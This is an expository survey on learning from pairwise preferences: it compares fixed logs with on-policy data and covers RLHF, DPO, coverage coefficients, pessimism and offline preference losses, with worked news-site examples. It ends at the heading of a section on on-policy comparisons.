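# Learning from fixed logs of pairwise preferences versus on-policy data in sequential decision making

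## The problem, the data and the measures of success

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from judgements that one option is better than another. People usually make these judgements, but sometimes a second model does. Researchers first used the approach on simulated robots and Atari games, and it is now a routine step in training chatbots. It is practical because most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, even if they can't say whether one deserves a 6 or a 7.

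Anyone who builds such a system has to choose between two sources of comparisons. A fixed log is collected before learning starts, and the learner cannot add to it. On-policy comparisons are between options sampled from the current version of the system in training. Reusing a log is inexpensive and exposes nobody to a half-trained system. New comparisons take money and time to collect, but they reflect what the system does now, while a log may reflect what a quite different system did a year ago. A large body of theory and a growing number of experiments address how much this difference matters and under what conditions.

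A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

### Bandits, duels and sequences

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) treats choosing an article for each visitor to a news site as a contextual bandit problem. In each round a context x arrives, consisting of the visitor and whatever the site knows about them. The site chooses one action y, an article, and observes a payoff for that article only, 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Its choice does not affect who arrives next, which makes the bandit simple.

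In a dueling bandit, the site shows a visitor two articles, y₁ and y₂, and records only which one the visitor prefers. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes this feedback with a table that gives, for each pair of options, the probability that the first beats the second. The options have no individual payoffs, and the probabilities need not agree with any ranking: politics may beat football, football beat science, and science beat politics. Such a cycle is an example of what researchers call general preferences.

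Now suppose the site plans a whole visit of H articles. The state is what the visitor has read so far, and each article changes it. A lurid story may win the first click but drive the visitor away before the third. The usual model is the Markov decision process, the subject of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). It consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how the next state depends on the current state and action. With preference feedback, a judge might say only which of two complete visits was better, so one answer is the only feedback on 2H choices of article.

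Language models fit either description. One can treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state, or take the bandit view and treat the whole response as one action. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) take the bandit view and call it a reasonable simplification, because the next state is just the old text with the new token added. Most of the theory on language models also uses the bandit view.

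### From comparisons to scores

To get from comparisons to something a learner can maximise, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Score differences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Real judgements are about as noisy as the low end of this range. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. This agreement rate differs from the 73% probability above, which is the chance that one person picks the better response. Two people who each pick the better response with probability p agree with probability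 p² + (1 − p)². If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, 73% agreement would mean p of about 84% and a score difference of about 1.6.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same answers as scores of 101 and 100, and the shift can differ for every context. A log of comparisons therefore cannot show whether a visitor liked both articles or was bored by both. Ouyang and colleagues chose an offset by shifting their scores so that human-written example responses averaged zero.

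The reward model is a function that the learner fits to comparisons so that it can score a single response. The learner fits it by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the n comparisons in the log, where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l is the loser.

### The KL-penalised objective

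With a score in hand, the obvious move is to look for the policy with the highest average score. In practice researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the policy from which preference training starts. For a chatbot this is usually a model already trained to imitate good answers. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over contexts x and over responses y drawn from π. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often produces things that π_ref hardly ever does. The number β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted to, and without a penalty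 the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the solution, take its logarithm and solve for the score, which gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into J(π) gives β E[log Z(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π = π*.

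So the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high scores. One extra point of score multiplies an option's relative odds by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Some results are easier to read in terms of η = 1/β, the strength of the tilt. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores in a given context, but this doesn't affect the best policy, because Z(x) absorbs any amount added equally to all of them.

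### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works toward this solution in two stages. The first fits a reward model to comparisons, and the second trains the policy to score well under that model, usually with the KL penalty. For the first stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. For the second, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that score well and limits the size of each update. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score, so the problem was a contextual bandit.

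Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the expression for r(x, y) just given. It contains Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same context, and in the difference Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log[π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

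This is a formula for human preferences with no reward model in it. Replace the unknown π* with the policy π in training, and look for the π under which the recorded answers are most probable. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Each DPO update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and does so more strongly when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The loss requires no samples from π, so DPO can train entirely on a file of old comparisons.

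RLHF and DPO start from the same objective and can use the same log. With unlimited comparisons covering every response, both would reach π*, but with limited data they may not. One visible difference is that RLHF samples responses from the policy as it trains, while DPO never does.

### Three things called "online"

Because of that difference, many authors, including Song and colleagues, call PPO-style RLHF an online method and DPO an offline one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) makes the same distinction. But "online" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one of them may not hold for the others.

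In the weakest sense of online learning, the policy generates new responses during training, but a reward model fitted to old judgements scores them. Standard RLHF with PPO is online only in this sense. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and every reward came from the model fitted beforehand. Fresh samples help the algorithm find which policy scores best under the reward model. However long PPO runs, they add no information about people's preferences, because the reward model depends only on the log. However, the same paper notes that the whole cycle can be repeated with comparisons of the new policy's responses, and a minority of its comparisons did come from PPO-trained policies, so there was some new labelling between cycles.

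In a stronger sense, both the responses and the labels are new. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes this. In round t the learner draws responses from its current policy π_t, asks for a preference, refits the scores and moves to π_{t+1}, always measuring the KL penalty from the original π_ref. With a fixed log, the fitted model has no influence on the data. Methods vary widely in how often they collect labels. *AERO* (2026) distinguishes methods that refresh the comparisons over a few iterations from methods that collect a new pair at every gradient step. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study an on-policy form of DPO that labels a new batch after each update, and they acknowledge in a footnote that batched methods are strictly only "partially online".

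In the strongest sense, the learner also chooses which comparisons to ask for, based on what it would learn from the answers. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) calls this active exploration, and calls it passive when the learner submits whatever pair the model produces. The system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) is active. For each prompt, it samples sixteen responses, predicts the outcome of every possible pair with a hundred slightly different reward models, and submits the pair on which the predictions vary most. For example, when a prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, a preference between "positive" and "Neutral." is informative, while one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." adds very little information.

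| Procedure | New responses | New labels | Pairs chosen for what they teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed log | no | no | no |
| Standard RLHF with PPO | yes | no | no |
| On-policy DPO | yes | yes | no |
| Information-directed exploration | yes | yes | yes |

Papers use "offline" and "online" differently. Asghari and colleagues use "offline RLHF" to mean fitting a reward model to responses from the starting policy, then training on fresh samples scored by that model. Song and colleagues call essentially the same procedure online. Asghari and colleagues also run a "periodic" version, which collects new labels after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons (25,600 in total), and an "online" version, which updates after each batch of 64.

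"On-policy" is narrower than "online". *BPO* (2024) defines learning as online if samples from intermediate policies keep entering the training data, and as on-policy only if the data always come from the same distribution as the policy being trained. A system that keeps adding new samples but still trains on last week's is online but off-policy.

### Distribution shift

In the news site example, the site has a log of comparisons from its old recommender, which is also the reference model, so the logging policy μ equals π_ref. We set β = 1 and consider one kind of visitor, for whom there are four articles. The table gives the true scores and the best policy π*, then the scores the site fitted to its log and the resulting policy.

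| Article | Log μ | True score | π* | π*/μ | Fitted score | Learned policy | Learned/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.60 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.28 |
| Politics | 0.30 | 1 | 0.390 | 1.30 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.76 |
| Science | 0.09 | 2 | 0.318 | 3.53 | 2 | 0.187 | 2.07 |
| Chess | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 5 | 0.416 | 41.6 |

The fitted scores are right for three articles and badly wrong for chess. An error like this can plausibly arise by chance. A log of 100 comparisons has 200 places, and chess fills about two of them. If chess appears in two comparisons, it has about a 16% probability of winning both, although it is no better than football. If it wins both, maximum likelihood pushes its score up without limit, and the fitted value of 5 is only the point where the software stopped.

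The reward model's average error on the log is only 0.05, because chess rarely appears there. But the learned policy shows chess 42% of the time, and the model's average error on the articles that policy shows is about 2.1. Distribution shift is this kind of difference between the situations and actions in the data and those the learned policy produces. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from logs, traces the difficulty to "what if" questions. A policy that improves on the logged behavior has to act differently, so the learner has to estimate what would have happened.

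The tutorial gives two causes of the shift. The first, which also occurs in the bandit problem, is that maximising a fitted score favours options that the fit overrates, and errors are largest where data are scarce. The second occurs only in the sequential problem, where the policy also changes which states occur. An unusual first article puts the visitor in a frame of mind that is rare in the log, so the estimates for the second article are worse too.

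### Coverage

Coverage describes how well a log represents the actions of a given policy. A common measure is the largest ratio between that policy's probabilities and the log's:

C(π) = max over x and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

A large C means poor coverage. Single-policy coverage requires a moderate C for one good policy, usually π*. In the table, C(π*) is 3.53, the largest entry in the π*/μ column, which belongs to science. All-policy coverage requires a moderate C for every policy that the learner might output. If any policy is allowed, this includes the policy that always shows chess, whose ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. If the old recommender had never shown chess, the all-policy coefficient would be infinite, but the single-policy coefficient would still be about 3.5 because π* would not show chess either.

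*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the single-policy coefficient C(π*) as a scale for logs. When C(π*) = 1, the log comes from the optimal policy, and imitating the logged behavior is enough. As C(π*) grows, the log contains more behavior that the optimal policy would not produce. In the sequential problem, the ratio compares how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the largest value over all H steps. Ratios computed over whole trajectories instead can be enormous.

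Song and colleagues define an intermediate notion, local coverage, which counts only policies within some KL distance of π_ref. In the example, π* lies at a distance of about 0.29, and the worst ratio among all policies that close to the reference is about 15, well below 100 and well above 3.53. Kim and colleagues define another, which measures coverage through features that articles or responses share, because a comparison of two science stories also provides information about a third. Their coefficient can be far smaller than the largest ratio. A claim that a method "needs coverage" is hard to assess without knowing which of these coefficients it involves.

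### Suboptimality and regret

The suboptimality of a policy is its shortfall from the best one, J(π*) − J(π). For the KL-penalised objective, the calculation that gave the solution above shows that this equals β KL(π ‖ π*). In the example, J is 0.74 for the best policy, 0.48 for the untrained reference model and −0.81 for the learned policy. The learned policy's suboptimality is therefore 1.55, and the site would have done better to keep its old recommender. If chess had lost its two comparisons instead of winning them, the policy would have dropped chess almost entirely, and its suboptimality would have been under 0.005. Overrating a rare option can do far more harm than underrating one, which often has almost no effect. This asymmetry is the reason for pessimism, the rule of judging each policy by the least favourable estimate consistent with the data.

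Suboptimality suits a learner that works from a log and delivers one policy at the end. Theorists usually state the result as a sample complexity: the number of comparisons n that brings the suboptimality below a target ε with high probability. For a learner that acts while it learns there is also regret, the sum of the shortfalls over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ over t = 1, …, T of [J(π*) − J(π_t)]

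Dueling bandits have their own version of regret, since the learner shows two options and either may be poor. In the common definition, given by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the regret of each option is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half, and the regret of the pair is the average of the two. If science is the best article, showing football against politics gives a regret of (0.38 + 0.23)/2, or about 0.31. Showing science against itself gives zero regret but no new information, so the learner has to balance exploring and exploiting.

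Regret matters when poor choices during learning harm users, as when visitors to a news site read bad articles. When paid labellers judge a chatbot's draft responses, a poor draft does little harm, so the suboptimality of the final policy matters instead. The two measures are related, because a policy picked uniformly at random from the T rounds of learning has an expected suboptimality of Regret(T)/T.

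Papers also differ in what they put in place of J. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) notes that work on fixed logs often aims at the plain average score. It uses that objective for fixed logs and the KL-penalised one for online learning, following the best earlier results in each setting. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, use the penalised objective for both. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* evaluates only the response that the fitted scores rank highest. The choice of objective can change which policy counts as better. The learned policy in the table beats the reference model by plain average score, 0.60 to 0.48, but is far worse by the penalised objective. If it is judged only by its top-ranked article, chess, it falls short of science by the full 2 points.

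## The case for fixed logs: pessimism and partial coverage

The practical argument for fixed logs is that they let a system learn without experimenting on the people it affects. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation and online education as examples. Accurate simulators of patients, users and students are hard to build, so a learner that experiments must do so on real people, and it does the most harm early on, before it has learned much. Hospitals and news sites, however, produce logs in the course of their normal work. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, make the same argument about health records and recordings of human driving, which exist in bulk, while trying out new treatments or driving policies is costly and risky.

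For chatbots the main expense is labelling. At a minute each, 10,000 comparisons take about 167 hours, and a method that labels every new policy's responses has to wait for that work before each update. AI judges reduce this expense but not the risk to patients. A log needs labelling only once. Developers can check it for careless labellers and private information before training, and can run several methods on the same data. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, add that offline training is considerably simpler, which matters for prototypes and for teams with little computing power.

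A log can also help test a policy before it is deployed. Importance sampling reweights each logged outcome by π(y | x)/μ(y | x), so the average estimates what would have happened under π. Jiang and Xie report that companies use this method for contextual bandits, often after adding a little randomness to the logging policy to keep the ratios manageable. Without good coverage, the estimate is unreliable. In the news site example, the learned policy gives chess a weight of 41.6, so the two places chess fills in the log would carry about 42% of the total weight.

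### Why the highest estimate misleads

The statistical problem from the chess example on the news site gets worse as the number of rare options grows. Suppose a log compares many options with the same baseline. Option A wins 600 of its 1,000 comparisons. A hundred rare options have only four comparisons each, and all of them are worse than the baseline, with a true win rate of 40%. Each rare option has a 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, chance of winning all four comparisons, so the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is about 93%. When that happens, a learner that picks the option with the highest observed win rate will choose a rare option with an observed rate of 100% over A, with 60%.

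A longer log does not help if some options remain rare. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every log size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best option makes up more than 90% of the log, but choosing the option with the highest average reward in the log still falls short of the best option by almost 0.3 in expectation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jin and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the shortfall into parts. Write p(a) for the true win rate of option a, p̂(a) for the observed one, a* for the best option and â for the chosen one. Then

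p(a*) − p(â) = [p̂(â) − p(â)] + [p(a*) − p̂(a*)] + [p̂(a*) − p̂(â)]

If A's true win rate is 0.6, a lucky loser gives 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second bracket averages zero over many logs, because which option is best does not depend on chance in the data. The first bracket does not average zero, because the learner chose â for its high observed win rate, even though each observed win rate is unbiased on its own. Jin and colleagues call the first bracket spurious correlation and the second intrinsic uncertainty.

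Pessimism deals with the first bracket by ranking options on a lower confidence bound, a value that the true win rate is unlikely to fall below. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its mean, gives a 95% lower bound of

p̂ − √(ln 20 / 2N)

for an option with N comparisons. For A this is 0.60 − 0.04, or about 0.56. For a lucky loser it is 1.00 − 0.61, or about 0.39, so the learner picks A.

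With 101 options, though, a 95% bound on each one could allow about five to fail. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore use a wider margin, b(a) = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N(a)), where K is the number of options and δ the allowed probability that any margin fails. With δ = 0.05 the bounds become 0.54 for A and slightly below zero for a lucky loser, which amounts to knowing nothing about it. When all the margins hold, a short chain of inequalities gives the guarantee:

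p(â) ≥ p̂(â) − b(â) ≥ p̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ p(a*) − 2b(a*)

The first and last steps follow from the margins, and the middle one holds because â has the highest lower bound. The shortfall is therefore at most twice the margin of the best option. If A is the best option, the shortfall is at most 0.13, no matter how little the log contains about the other hundred.

Pessimism can also make the learner miss a better option. If one of the rare options beat the baseline 90% of the time, the learner would still choose A, because four comparisons are too few to show it. With the wider margin, even an option that wins every comparison needs 20 of them to overtake A, and a learner with a fixed log cannot collect the other 16.

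### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

For years, theorists studying learning from logs avoided the problem of bad options that look good by chance by assuming that logs had no rare options. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) gives a simple version of this assumption, all-policy coverage, and credits it to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos. In Chen and Jiang's analysis, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C, the largest coefficient of any policy at any step.

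The assumption is needed because a standard algorithm fits a value function to the log, which controls the average error on the log, and then acts greedily on the fit. Where the greedy policy will go isn't known in advance, so the proof needs the log to cover every possibility. Chen and Jiang also show that these methods cannot avoid some such condition in sequential problems. If the rules of the environment can be arbitrary, even the most favourable data distribution does not allow learning from a reasonable number of samples.

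In simple cases, however, all-policy coverage is far too strict a requirement. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two options, a good one that fills most of the log and a bad one that hardly appears, much like chess in the news site's log. The lucky-loser log has the same problem. It contains 1,400 comparisons, 1,000 of which are of A, so the coefficient is 1.4 for always choosing A and 350 for always choosing a given rare option. A sample requirement proportional to C is 250 times larger if C is 350 instead of 1.4.

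Pessimism makes it possible to learn a good policy from logs that cover the optimal policy well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Jin and colleagues proved this for sequential problems with an algorithm that works backwards from the last step and subtracts an uncertainty margin from the estimated value at each one. The learned policy's value falls short of the optimal policy's by at most twice the sum of the margins along the optimal policy's path. The result needs no coverage assumption, since poor coverage of that path just makes the bound large. It also allows the people collecting the data to change their behavior as they go, as the operators of a news site would. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on the guarantee by more than factors involving the number of features and steps.

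Rashidinejad and colleagues expressed the same idea with the single-policy coefficient C(π*). With one context, pessimism has a shortfall of order √(C(π*)/n), ignoring logarithms, and no method does better in the worst case once C(π*) is at least 2. The learner does nearly as well as any policy the log covers, so the guarantee is still useful when the log covers a decent policy but not the best one.

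They also found that when the best option fills more than half the log, choosing the most common option has an expected shortfall that shrinks exponentially with n, far faster than pessimism's. (This cruder rule also works in the lucky-loser log, where A fills 71%.) With one context, no setting of the margin gives the best rate both in such logs and in logs where the best option is less common. With S ≥ 2 contexts, this conflict disappears, and pessimism has a shortfall of order √(S(C(π*) − 1)/n) + S/n, again ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible for every value of C(π*). If the optimal policy produced the log, the first term is zero, and the learner does as well as one that imitates the log, without having to know which policy produced it.

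*Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) cites evidence that pessimism may have no unique role in learning from logs, but finds it effective for obtaining guarantees relative to a chosen comparison policy, which seems the right way to describe its benefit. If the best option is rare in the log, pessimism will probably miss it, while a less cautious rule might find it. Pessimism is attractive when there is reason to think the log contains good behavior, as logs from competent doctors or a well-run website usually do.

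### Pessimism with comparisons

The results on coverage so far assume that the log records a reward for each action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extended them to comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and a score that is linear in known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the response and θ is a list of unknown weights. In a language model, φ could be the output of the network's second-to-last layer. They judge a policy by its average score, with no KL penalty. Their method has three steps.

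The first is ordinary maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate θ̂ of the weights.

The second step builds a confidence set around θ̂. For each comparison, take the difference between the features of the two responses, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the log, and it records which directions in feature space the comparisons have tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

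(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ) ≤ c² [(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

Here c is a constant, B limits the size of the weights, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions that the log covers well and long in directions that it barely covers. γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest score difference the model allows. If differences can reach 1, γ is about 0.20. If they can reach 5, γ is about 0.007, and the same precision takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. Lopsided comparisons provide little information because the favourite wins almost every time, whether the score difference is large or very large.

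The third step gives each policy its worst value over the confidence set and picks the policy for which this is highest. Write φ(π) for the average features of the responses that π produces, and f for the square root of the right-hand side above. The worst value is

(φ(π) − v)·θ̂ − f √[(φ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)]

This is again an estimate minus a margin, and the margin is large for responses whose features the log has rarely contrasted.

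The vector v is a reference point, included because the log contains only comparisons. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). They share the first feature, so comparing them provides no information about its weight, and if v is zero, the margin for each response grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the shared feature has no effect on which response is better. If v is the feature list of the second response, that response has a value of zero, and the margin for the first depends only on the second feature, which the log covers. The pessimistic estimate then measures how much worse than the reference a policy could be, which can be estimated from comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the log as v.

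The resulting guarantee has the same form as the one for a single context. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is at most

2f √[(φ(π*) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π*) − v)]

The square root, Λ, is a single-policy coverage coefficient, measured in features relative to v. Since f shrinks like √(d/n), reaching error ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to dΛ²/(γ²ε²). Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When v is zero, d exceeds 6 and n is large enough, no method can guarantee a suboptimality below a constant times Λ√(d/n) across all problems with coefficient at most Λ. Pessimism is therefore optimal up to constants if one treats the range of the scores as fixed.

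Plain maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. The paper's appendix shows why with an example that has four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True score | Comparisons in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

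The log covers the best response, a₄, well even though a₄ never appears in it. a₄ differs from a₃ only in the second feature, which is also the only difference between a₁ and a₂, and the log compares those two n − 1 times. The first weight, however, depends entirely on the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability 27%. When it does, the fit makes the first weight positive, and the learner chooses a₁ or a₂, with a suboptimality of at least 1.0. Extra comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not correct this, so for long logs the average suboptimality stays at about 0.27 or more. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of 0.1. They state it for every n above 1, although one step of the proof uses n above 500.

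Pessimism with v set to zero avoids the trap. When the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case scores of a₁ and a₂ are at most their true scores, −0.9 and −1.0. The score of a₃ is zero by construction. The learner therefore starts with a₃, which scores only 0.1 below the best action, and moves to a₄ once the log is long enough to show that the second weight is positive. Zhu and colleagues ran both methods on this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times for each log size. The maximum likelihood weights converged when error was measured in the directions the log had tested, but only the pessimistic policy became good.

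Logs often contain rankings of several responses, which learners usually split into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Zhu and colleagues show that learning from these pairs also converges and gives a good policy when combined with pessimism. Fitting the whole ranking at once uses more of the information in the long run. In simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, it had a smaller error than splitting into pairs, and the gap was wider for nine.

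### Which options must be connected

When responses share no features, each has its own score, and it matters which pairs the log contains. Suppose the news site has compared football with politics and science with chess, but neither of the first two with either of the last two. Adding 10 to the scores of both science and chess leaves every predicted probability in the log unchanged, so more comparisons within the two pairs can't show whether science is better than football. The log can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each option and a line between any two that it compares. To rank all the options, this graph has to be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. The scores can then only shift by the same amount together, which doesn't affect any comparison, and Zhu and colleagues rule out this shift by requiring the scores to add up to zero.

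A single comparison between the two halves connects them, but only weakly. In the matrix Σ, the uncertainty about two options joined by a single chain is proportional to the sum of 1/N over the links, where N is the number of comparisons on each link. In the lucky-loser log, A and a rare option are linked only through the baseline, so the sum is 1/1,000 + 1/4 = 0.251. Nearly all of it comes from the rare option's four comparisons, so a million more comparisons of A with the baseline would barely reduce it.

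For a language model, the drawing can never be literally connected, because a typical log contains only a handful of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt. Shared features have to provide the links, as they did between a₁ and a₄. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the features, since two responses with similar features may differ in a way that matters to people.

### Pessimism without a confidence set

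One objection is that nobody can compute these confidence sets for the reward models used in practice. The ellipsoid requires a score that is linear in fixed features, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the whole network, not just its last layer. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They extend the bound on the estimation error to nonlinear scores, but the extended bound includes a term that depends on how sharply the score curves as the parameters change, and this term does not shrink as n grows. They leave removing it as an open problem.

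One reply is to approximate pessimism without building a confidence set. Zhu and colleagues mention several existing algorithms that do this by lowering the estimated value of poorly covered actions. They also suggest that keeping the trained policy close to the original one with a KL penalty, as Ouyang and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose. Researchers dispute whether a KL penalty is an adequate substitute, and one alternative, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces it with a penalty that grows much faster as the policy moves away from the original.

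*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) offers a reply that stays closer to the theory. It turns the confidence set into a penalty. For each policy π, the method looks for the reward model r that minimises

L(r) + α E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where L(r) is the usual maximum likelihood loss on the log, y comes from π, y₀ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and α is a weight. The method then chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest. The reward model has to explain the log while giving π as low a score as it can relative to the baseline, which has the same function as the vector v.

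In the lucky-loser example, leaving out the KL term and setting α to 10, the minimisation lowers A's predicted win rate only from 0.600 to 0.590, since a larger change would fit 1,000 comparisons badly. A lucky loser has only four comparisons, too few to offset the penalty, so its score falls to the lowest value the model allows. The learner picks A without computing a margin. In a large model, the minimum is still hard to find exactly, and someone has to choose α. But the paper's subtitle, *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*, refers to a method that takes less computation. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, ordinary training to imitate given responses, and adding its loss to preference training can replace the inner minimisation.

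### What common offline losses can attain

Most people who train on fixed logs use DPO or one of its relatives, with no explicit pessimism. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies what such methods can achieve. They all measure how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than a base policy does, and they differ mainly in the loss they apply to this log-ratio. DPO uses a logistic loss, while IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss that pulls the log-ratio towards a fixed target.

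Earlier work had shown that these methods cannot always find the best policy under general preferences, where the natural target is the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Agarwal and colleagues therefore chose a more modest benchmark, the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair at once. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, this is π*, the solution of the KL-penalised objective. They proved that a policy with nearly minimal loss is close to the benchmark if the log covers the benchmark policy and the loss curves sharply enough around its minimum.

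The way this result measures closeness makes it easier to achieve what looks like single-policy coverage without pessimism. Agarwal and colleagues bound KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the benchmark's responses, while the suboptimality in the KL-penalised objective is β KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the learned policy's responses. For the news site policy that overrates chess, the first divergence is about 0.51 and the second is 1.55. The first penalises a policy much less for often producing bad responses, as long as it still produces the good ones too.

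The curvature condition affects the two losses differently. The squared loss used by IPO curves equally everywhere, while the logistic loss used by DPO flattens as the log-ratio grows, so DPO's guarantee weakens exponentially with the range of log-ratios. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as the judge. Summary quality improved at a similar rate with both losses at first, but with DPO it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with IPO it stayed high. By the end, the average log-ratio was about 73 for DPO and under 5 for IPO, and the estimated curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0 respectively. One small model on one task is weak evidence, and the squared loss corresponds to a less realistic account of how people choose. But both runs used the same log, so the log alone cannot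 explain the collapse.

Hu and colleagues find a different fault in DPO, IPO and a wide class of similar losses. They prove that, under mild conditions, if the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, any such loss that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make it worse on the ideal ones, because the loss pushes the policy away from the reference model on every prompt. How much this matters depends on the target. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy is always a tilted version of the reference model, so moving away from it is intended. Hu and colleagues instead aim for an ideal policy that does not depend on where training starts. Their own offline loss, EXPO, avoids the problem. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, where a stronger model judges the answers, EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, against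 16.7% for DPO. The uncorrected rates were almost equal at 14.6%.

They argue more broadly from this that part of the disadvantage found for fixed logs may come from the loss and not from the data, because most of the experiments that favour fresh samples used DPO or a close relative to represent offline learning.

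## The case for comparisons drawn from the current policy

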